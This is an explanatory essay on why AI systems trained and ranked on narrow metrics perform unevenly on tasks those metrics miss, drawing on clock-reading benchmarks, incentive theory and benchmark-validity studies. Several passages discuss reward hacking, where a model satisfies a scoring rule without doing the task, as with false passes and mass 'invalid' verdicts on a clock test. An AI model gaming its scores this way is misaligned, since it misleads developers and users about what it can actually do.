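# How AI systems optimised on narrow metrics perform on tasks the metrics miss

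## What counts as a shortfall, and how AI systems are trained and scored

AI developers train their systems to raise numerical scores, then compare the finished systems on other scores. These scores cover only part of the work people use the systems for, and performance on the rest can be much worse than those scores would lead people to expect. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model, Deep Think, earned 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, compares that result with performance on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.7% for people.

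Clock scores have risen since. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 66.7% by September. The same model scores 82.9% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two runs may have used different settings, but the model still misreads one clock in three while solving most problems of a kind few specialists could attempt. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its later flagship scores 98% on the same mathematics problems.

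A gap like this is a shortfall, meaning that the system performs worse on a type of task than one would expect from its scores on measured tasks. The term does not imply a cause. Training hard for mathematics may have held back clock reading, or the two may be unrelated.

### Where "jagged" comes from

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged", which goes back to a 2023 experiment. The experiment used that year's GPT-4, so its results are out of date as a measure of AI ability, but its design still explains the term. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

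About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks around inventing and launching a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The other consultants got a business case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Both kinds of work looked like ordinary consulting, so the consultants had little indication of which kind GPT-4 could do well.

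VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's authors. Jaggedness now means unevenness in a system's abilities compared with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and researchers have since tried to express it in a single jaggedness index. The experiment's researchers picked the case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the 19-point figure measures the harm from relying on the model in that case and doesn't measure how common such cases are.

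### How developers train and score a model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, often with images, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. This stage doesn't single out particular subjects, such as clocks or olympiad problems, so the model learns little about things the data seldom contain. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question when before it might only have continued the text.

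In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying given ones. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they choose. In the standard version, if the reward model scores the two answers *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), so a wider gap in scores means a more confident prediction. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward.

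The other main source of training signal is a program that checks the result. This works for verifiable tasks, such as a sum with a known answer or code that comes with tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew wide attention to this method in January 2025 with its R1 model, which Stanford HAI describes as having learned to reason without labelled data. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, fixed rules score them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. Tasks for which nobody can write a checker provide no signal of this kind.

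A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, buyers and journalists use to compare finished systems. Unlike training, running a benchmark does not change the model. The rule matters as much as the tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, each model attempts 161 tasks three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct. The leader in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, got credit for 103 tasks, or 64%. If one correct answer in three had been enough, the leading models' scores would have been much closer, because the models differ mostly in consistency. A metric is any such score, whether it is used to train models or to rank finished systems. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after.

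### How tasks escape the numbers

Some shortfalls go unnoticed because nobody measures the task. When Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested models on clocks and calendars in *Lost in Time*, the large benchmarks for vision models already covered geometry, logic, coding and advanced mathematics, but included very little on telling the time. Illingworth describes a task that is still unmeasured. Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested that he open a permanent chat channel for his newsletter's readers and called it low maintenance. Planning includes judging whether a plan fits the hours a particular person has, and no dataset contains that answer.

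Other tasks have a benchmark but play no part in the reward. Clock reading may have been one of these since Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, but outsiders cannot tell, because he keeps the full set of clocks private and developers seldom publish exactly what they reward. Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because somebody had turned clock reading into a benchmark, and he points to the rise from 13.3% at launch to 66.7% a year later. The timing fits his explanation, but a general improvement in how models handle images would produce the same rise. The rise is also somewhat smaller than those two figures suggest, because the basis of the score seems to have changed. The launch percentages correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 143, and the later ones to whole numbers out of 180. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 13.3% at launch, has 18.9% on a later leaderboard in ClockBench's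 *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

Developers reward other tasks, but through a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Passing tests stands in for working software, and a rater's preference stands in for a helpful answer. The website Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues in which additional Arena-style data raised performance on tests derived from Arena. A high Arena rank may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the site.

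Tasks that nobody measures and tasks that are scored badly need different remedies. Wider coverage, meaning a larger share of the relevant task types in the benchmark suite or the reward, helps with unmeasured tasks but not with those already included and badly scored.

Much of the worry about narrow metrics draws on two older observations. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

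### Forms of shortfall

A low score on a neglected task can mean several things, and ClockBench happens to supply an example of most of them.

A regression is a drop in performance from an earlier version of the same system. On the ClockBench leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 Pro scores 14.4% and its successor, GPT-5 Pro, scores 11.1%. The difference is six clocks out of 180, which could be due to chance. Apparent regressions of this size are common when two versions are compared on a short test.

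A lag occurs when performance on a task improves more slowly than performance on measured tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 8.3% on the clock test, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 8.9% in a chart published by Stanford HAI. Opus 4.6 led the Arena ranking at the time, but it had read only one more clock correctly. A search for regressions would have missed this lag because the score had not fallen.

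Fragility is a loss of performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested GPT-4.1 on clocks set to 150 random times. Its average error was just under four minutes on ordinary faces and about 62 minutes on faces with thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. The change in the clocks' hands is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it handles later. A test with only ordinary faces would not have revealed its effect.

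A false pass occurs when the grader accepts an output although the system has not done the task properly, which makes the score too high. In ClockBench the model first has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time, and at launch 37 of the 180 clocks did not. xAI's Grok 4 declared 63.3% of all the clocks invalid. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, this technically gave it the most correct answers of any model, although its accuracy at reading the time was 0.7%. A program that answered "invalid" every time would get 20.6% of the verdicts right without examining the clocks. If training rewarded such verdicts and a model learned to produce them, that would be specification gaming (also known as reward hacking), which means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule without doing what its designers intended. Excessive caution could also explain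 Grok 4's behaviour.

### Rival explanations of a low score

The narrow-optimisation hypothesis is that training a system towards some scores weakened it, or held it back, on tasks those scores don't measure. Before accepting this as the explanation for a particular shortfall, one has to address at least four more ordinary explanations.

The task may be hard for this kind of system, even though people find it easy. Safar suggests in ClockBench that clocks demand reasoning within the image, where models are weaker than they are in text. The Decoder reports a result that supports him. Once a model had read a clock correctly, it almost always answered the follow-up questions too, which involved adding time, rotating a hand or changing time zone, so the difficulty lay mainly in reading the clock. But if difficulty were the only cause, models from different developers should fail to a similar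 degree, whatever each developer rewards, and they should keep failing. That was roughly the case at launch, when every model tested failed on the same 61.7% of the clocks. By March 2026, scores in Stanford HAI's chart ranged from 8.9% to 50.6%, which is hard to explain by a barrier common to all the models.

Scarce data is a more plausible explanation for errors in reading clocks. Photographs of clocks cluster around 10:10, the time advertisers prefer, so training data contains few examples of most other times. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning an early version of GPT-4o, which had consistently failed on their synthetic clocks, on examples covering the full range of times. Afterwards, it read unseen clocks from the same set fairly well. They then gave the newer GPT-4.1 a further 300 examples of each kind of face. Its average error fell from 232 seconds to 34 on ordinary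 faces, from 23 minutes to 13 on distorted dials, and only from 62 minutes to 48 on faces with altered hands.

More data therefore fixed the errors on familiar clock faces but left much of the error on unfamiliar ones, partly because GPT-4.1 mixed up the hands. On 45 of the altered faces, it mistook one hand for another and was off by 2.8 hours on average, compared with about 15 minutes on the faces where it told them apart. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to identify hands by their thickness, which works for most pictures of clocks.

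Scarce training data and narrow optimisation are partly linked, since developers have little reason to collect examples of a task nobody scores. Comparing a model with its earlier versions can still help distinguish the two causes. If data were scarce from the start, the skill should be missing at every stage, including just after pre-training. If later training for other goals damaged the skill, an earlier version of the model should have it or learn it more easily.

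A missing tool is the simplest explanation for a shortfall to test. A chat model cannot know the current time unless the surrounding software supplies it, and changing the reward would not alter that. The test is to give the model the tool without changing its weights and see whether the shortfall disappears. Often it does not. The models in VIALS-AA could run code and inspect the images, but they still got many questions wrong after long inspection. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% compared with 59%.

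Finally, a system may fall short because of poor elicitation. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and surrounding software used to draw out what a model can do, and a poor choice of these makes a capable system look incapable. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators to draw three clocks at three given times. The 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34% of images when the request gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the positions of the hands in words. Adding a drawn reference dial to the description raised the figure to 75%. The models' weights did not change, so more than half of the apparent failure came from the request. Such changes do not always help. On ClockBench in 2025, larger budgets for reasoning before the answer made little difference. A shortfall that remains after a serious search for better prompts is much more likely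 to be an effect of training.

Evidence in favour of narrow optimisation would come from a comparison in which only the training differs. A researcher takes two copies of one model, trains one on a narrow reward, and tests both on a task the reward does not cover. The difference in their performance shows transfer, which is the effect, positive or negative, that training on one type of task has on performance in another.

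Public leaderboards offer only rough substitutes for this. On ClockBench, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 shows the same pattern, with 32.8% for the chat version and 11.1% for the reasoning version at high effort. Training for long chains of reasoning may have weakened the models' ability to read images, but the gaps could also arise if the two versions of each model were trained on different images. If impossible clocks still count towards the score, a model that readily calls clocks invalid could gain up to 37 correct answers, enough to explain nearly all of the GPT-5 gap but not all of Qwen's.

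## Why optimising a partial measure can cost the rest

Neither the ClockBench scores nor theory can settle whether training GPT-5 to reason at length weakened its clock reading. But economists and computer scientists have worked out when raising one score should hurt or help performance on other tasks. Their models are simple, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit AI training.

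### Paying for one of two tasks

Around 1990, people in the United States disagreed about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model in which the opponents can be right, and a fixed salary can even be better than any bonus.

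In the model, an employer benefits from several tasks but can measure only some of them, often inaccurately. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort is a burden to the worker, and each extra unit is a greater burden than the last. The worker therefore adds effort to a task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra burden. When two tasks compete for the same time and attention, a higher rate for one draws effort away from the other.

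Suppose the employer can measure only the first of two tasks. The best rate of pay for that task is then

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how much it rises with effort on the same task. The denominator lowers the rate when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (*σ*²).

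The best rate depends heavily on the sign of *C*₁₂. In a simple case, the measure is perfectly accurate, which makes the denominator 1, and a little more effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer. If *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the tasks compete, and the best rate is 0.5, half of what extra effort on the measured task is worth. If *C*₁₂ is the same size but negative, work on the measured task makes the other one easier, and the best rate rises to 1.5. So the economic model doesn't imply that employers should always avoid rewarding what they can measure.

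Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a home contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the contractor's care and courtesy, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided, so under a fixed price the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the effort into punctuality. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result requires that each hour spent on one activity takes an hour from the other. If the trade-off is weaker, a small bonus can be worthwhile.

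Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent representatives elsewhere. Other differences between the sales districts could also contribute to this pattern.

### From workers to training runs

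The analogy with AI training is partly sound. A developer has limited computing time, training examples and engineers' hours, much as a teacher has a limited school day. A reward for mathematics and code directs those resources towards those subjects.

Optimising a partial measure can lead to cheating as well as neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating. Students could then pass without having the skills being tested. An AI system can also produce false passes like these if they earn a reward.

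The analogy between employees and AI models fails partly because a model does not dislike effort or risk, which an employment contract has to take into account. The simplest remedy for employees, a fixed salary, also fails for models. It works only if people do some of every task without a bonus, whereas a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward. The nearest equivalent is to train less on the narrow reward and rely more on what the model learned in pre-training.

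A skill that a model learns from one task may also be useful in another, whereas a teacher who spends an hour on test practice can't spend that hour on anything else.

The economic model arguably fits the developer better than it fits the AI system. Developers have private costs and several tasks, and buyers judge developers partly by benchmark scores. If a higher ranking brings in customers and better handling of unmeasured tasks does not, the developer has the same incentive as the teacher to favour what is measured.

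Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could similarly train one model intensively on verifiable tasks and use a separate model for other work, but would lose any benefit that training on one kind of task brings to the other.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a version of the problem with no worker to motivate. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person writes a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and a machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

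Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached the highest score.

That outcome need not be bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it must be bad. First, for any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually reduces the person's total value to any chosen level, however low. The compactness condition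 is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. It holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value of spending more resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks content for users. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

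Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the two omitted attributes at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the measured attributes end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The zero limit restricts the loss, and a much worse outcome requires an attribute that can fall much further. Researchers have found similar rises and falls when training language models against learned rewards.

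One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in real value. But designers omit attributes because they cannot list or measure them all, so it is hard to tell a machine to leave them alone. Developers who train language models often use a cruder method, penalising answers that had a low probability under the earlier version of the model. This limits how much the model changes but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

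Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose replacing the proxy at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because the machine could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. They therefore assume that the machine diverts resources but never wastes them. The person can then reward the *J* attributes on which extra resources are currently worth most, let the machine run briefly, and choose again. Each round improves the outcome if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the ranking example, the designer would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop.

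Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to implement. Adding new benchmarks as old ones become too easy resembles their second remedy, but only if developers add the tasks that now matter most. They may instead add the tasks that are easiest to score.

A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of faulty proxy. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, some use a different quantity to represent the same concept, and some measure the right quantity over too small an area. The researchers trained agents on nine such proxies in four environments and recorded whether the true reward fell, and whether it changed suddenly, as the models grew.

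*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy whose flaw is a small reward for something useful only as a means to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, *M*, but then commits the agent to a long period that earns little. Staying at the intermediate stage earns an average of *M*/20 per time step. If collecting *M* takes many more than 20 time steps, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay at the intermediate stage and never pursue the goal. Making the proxy cover more would not fix this, because it already includes the goal.

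### How transfer changes the answer

The omitted-attribute theorem assumes that neglecting one attribute frees resources for another, but this need not be true of skills in an AI model. If training on mathematics also improves planning, making the model worse at planning may free no resources for mathematics. In that case, the first step of the proof fails.

A small example shows how much depends on this. A developer has 100 units of training to divide between tasks A and B, giving *a* units to A and *b* units to B. Each unit spent on A also contributes *t* units' worth of training to B, so *t* measures the transfer. Performance on each task is the square root of its effective training, which means that early units help more than later ones. The total value is

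√*a* + √(*b* + *t* × *a*).

If the reward covers only A, all 100 units go to A, and the value is 10 + √(100*t*). The table compares this with the best division of the same budget.

| Transfer, *t* | Value with all training on A | Best split between A and B | Value of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50 / 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 13.2 | 58 / 42 | 14.5 |
| 0.2 | 14.5 | 69 / 31 | 15.0 |
| about 0.38 | 16.2 | 100 / 0 | 16.2 |

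Without transfer, the developer loses 4.1 points of value by using the narrow reward. A transfer of a tenth reduces the loss to about 1.4, because B would otherwise get no training and the first units are worth the most. The loss disappears when moving a unit of training from A to B no longer raises the total value. Starting with everything on A, the move lowers performance on A by about 1/20 and raises performance on B by about (1 − *t*)/(2√(100*t*)). These are equal when *t* is about 0.38. At that level of transfer or higher, a developer who cares about both tasks equally does best by training only on A.

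Even then, B's performance reaches only 6.2, compared with 10 for A. So a lag on an unmeasured task doesn't show that the developer divided the training badly.

Transfer can also be negative, but the system must then have some skill at B to lose. Suppose pre-training has given B the equivalent of 25 units, so that performance on B starts at 5, and the developer again spends all 100 units on A. With no transfer, B stays at 5 while A improves, which is a lag. With *t* = 0.1, B rises to 5.9. With *t* = −0.1, B falls to 3.9, which is a regression. Total value rises from 5 to 13.9 even with the regression, so a developer who looked only at the total would see no sign of it.

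The square roots and the equal weights are arbitrary choices, and different ones would move the threshold. But in real systems too, the loss from a narrow reward depends on the size and sign of transfer between tasks. Only training experiments can measure these, and the results may differ for every pair of tasks.

### When users and benchmarks weight tasks differently

A system can also disappoint its users even when training has done no harm. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a short calculation to argue that benchmark scores mislead an organisation when its mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's.

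Sort tasks into types and find the system's error rate on each. The benchmark's average error is the sum, over all types, of the type's share of the benchmark multiplied by its error rate. The average error in use is the same sum with shares of actual use in place of benchmark shares. Subtracting one from the other gives

error in use − benchmark error = sum over task types of (use share − benchmark share) × error rate.

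Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of routine tasks, 10% of moderately hard tasks and 40% of hard tasks. On a benchmark of 70% routine, 25% moderate and 5% hard tasks, its error rate would be 5.9%. In an organisation whose work is 30% routine, 30% moderate and 40% hard, the error rate would be 19.6%. The change in hard tasks adds 14 points, the change in moderate tasks adds 0.5 and the change in routine tasks subtracts 0.8, for a total difference of 13.7 points.

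Gans writes that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses the system most on the tasks it handles worst. To match the formula, "most" has to mean "more than the benchmark does". An organisation with 60% routine, 25% moderate and 15% hard tasks uses the system mainly for routine tasks, which it handles best, yet still has an error rate of 9.7%. If the system made errors equally often on every type of task, the mix would not matter.

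With the same numbers, a benchmark can steer a developer towards the wrong improvement. Eliminating errors on routine tasks lowers the benchmark's error by 1.4 points, while halving the error rate on hard tasks lowers it by only 1 point. For the organisation with 40% hard tasks, the first improvement lowers error by 0.6 points and the second by 8. Gans therefore recommends that providers publish scores by task category, so that each buyer can apply its own weights. This helps only with tested categories, and buyers have to know their own mix of tasks. If some errors do more damage than others, buyers also have to weight for that.

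*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating what a system knows as points scattered along a line of possible tasks. The system has to interpolate between points, and its expected error is largest in the middle of a gap. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so the average span experienced by someone crossing it is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the points fall at random, because a randomly chosen task then lands in a gap that is on average twice as long as the typical one.

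Adding knowledge shortens the gaps but leaves them uneven. With twice as many supports, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve. Reliable warnings about uncertainty would make an uneven system more useful, because users who can see where the supports are can keep to the short spans.

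The bridge result depends on a benchmark that counts each gap once, whatever its length. A benchmark with tasks in the same proportions as users' tasks would give a figure of 6.8 metres, which would not be misleading. Gans takes the system's errors as given in both arguments, so neither can show that narrow training caused them.

### Karpathy's account of where ability grows

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on Tesla's Autopilot, offers an explanation of where the errors come from. He argues that the best predictor of how well AI will do a task is whether the task is verifiable, because a model can practise verifiable tasks. To practise, the model must be able to start each attempt from scratch, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Karpathy expects fast progress in mathematics and code, which meet these requirements. He expects creative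 and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense, because they depend on imitation or on generalisation from other training.

By April 2026 Karpathy thought this explanation was incomplete. In the edited transcript of a talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he describes the pattern as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". For example, he attributes the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 largely to chess data that OpenAI had added to pre-training, though many people took it as a sign of general progress. He also says that leading models could restructure 100,000 lines of code but might still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car.

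In a post on X after the talk, Karpathy (2026) also argued that potential revenue determines what developers include in reinforcement learning. He wrote that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

The talk's summary expresses these ideas as a rough formula, with a jump in capability proportional to verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Karpathy had a language model write the summary, which he read before publishing. The formula doesn't appear in the transcript and should be treated with caution. Because the factors are multiplied, a task with almost no economic value should show almost no jump, which fits poorly with his own chess example. Economic value also seems to work mainly by attracting training attention and data, so its effect may be counted twice.

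The economic models support part of Karpathy's account. The multitask model predicts that developers who can reward only some tasks will concentrate training on those that are both checkable and profitable. None of the models implies that the other tasks must lag, because that depends on how well the training transfers to them, and Karpathy accepts that it may generalise.

He also says that almost any task can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having several language models judge a piece of writing. The reward would then include writing, but through a proxy, so writing might go from being unmeasured to being badly scored.

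Outsiders have little data on how much each factor matters. If they infer that a laboratory cared about a task because its model does the task well, the theory becomes impossible to refute. For example, a program can generate unlimited clock faces and check every answer, yet the best models read clocks badly in 2025. This counts against verifiability as the only cause. It is compatible with the later version of the theory, in which developers must also care about the task, but almost any result would be compatible with that version unless someone measures training attention separately from performance.

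## Which tasks benchmarks cover, and how well they measure them

The benchmark results that developers publish with each new model are one public sign of what they pay attention to. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) examined the benchmarks listed at the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The three launches used 37 different benchmarks in total.

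The researchers classified the mental functions these benchmarks test using a three-tier scheme by Liu and colleagues. The first tier contains functions that AI systems already perform well, such as understanding language and recognising faces. The second contains those on which AI has made partial progress, including planning, logical reasoning and working memory. The third contains those that AI research has rarely explored, such as social reasoning, self-reflection and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to change strategy when the rules change. The researchers placed each benchmark in the highest tier of any function it tests.

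Nearly all the benchmarks were in the second tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the model has to work out, and τ²-bench, in which the model has to keep track of what a customer knows while helping them solve a problem. Several of the tests OpenAI used when it launched GPT-4 in 2023 reached only the first tier. Developers have since moved to harder tests, but few of these reach the third tier.

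This method has several weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to assign the labels and repeated the labelling 50 times to check that it was stable, but the model may have made the same mistakes each time. Liu and colleagues put functions in the third tier because AI research had rarely explored them, so the scheme itself partly explains why few benchmarks cover them. Some third-tier functions, such as touch and the regulation of the body, hardly matter for a chatbot. Finally, the launch documents don't list every private test or reward, so a function missing from them may still have been part of training.

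### Benchmarks compared with jobs

Comparing benchmarks with jobs avoids the circularity, because the categories come from outside AI research. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps in a browser or other software. They sampled about 10,300 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5 to match each one to job families and work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with GPT-5's matches about 90% of the time.

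Programming tasks dominate the benchmarks, but all computer and mathematical work accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. People in the fields in this table do most of their work on computers, so benchmark designers can't justify skipping these fields on the grounds that much of the work is physical, as they might with nursing or construction.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
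|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly, concentrating on getting information and working with computers. These activities make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important each activity is to them. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, although most jobs do. Wang and colleagues think designers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check, which fits Karpathy's account of where developers direct their training.

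Coverage looks much higher if a category counts as covered when it has at least one task. The 43 benchmarks then cover 56.5% of job families and 85.4% of work activities, figures that match 13 of 23 and 35 of 41. Legal work counts as covered, despite its 0.3% share.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and finds that they cover only 24. The 17 missing activities are physical or managerial. The two studies used different benchmarks and matching rules, so any coverage figure depends heavily on how generously someone matches benchmarks to activities. Coverage is weak even for some of the 24. Only two benchmarks cover developing objectives and strategies, and one is the bar exam for lawyers. Assisting and caring for others has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions.

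Employment is also an imperfect measure of what people use AI for. If they use it mainly for programming, a benchmark suite full of programming tasks may represent their needs quite well. Gans's formula for the gap between benchmark error and error in use requires each task's share of actual use, which employment figures do not provide. Usage logs, such as the millions of Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues analysed, are a better source for these shares. But logs underrepresent the tasks a system does badly, because people stop using it for them.

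### Whether a test measures what it is named after

A benchmark can cover the right kind of task and still measure it poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each one, experts recorded how the paper defined the ability to be measured, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and how it supported its claims.

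Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance.

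The choice of questions can limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

A review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, cited in Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026, found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Exam questions usually supply the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to work out which facts to look for.

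Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, separate it from other skills such as following an output format, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have seen the questions in training, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability. Bean and colleagues applied this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with its use as evidence of general logical reasoning.

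The percentages in the review are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic benchmarks better than those in launch documents.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" match how models score. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less.

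The reasoning tests ranked models similarly to each other, but their rankings matched those from the knowledge tests about equally well. The tests may be measuring something broader than their names suggest, or one general ability may raise scores on both kinds. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate these explanations. By contrast, safety tests with the same label, such as bias, often ranked models differently.

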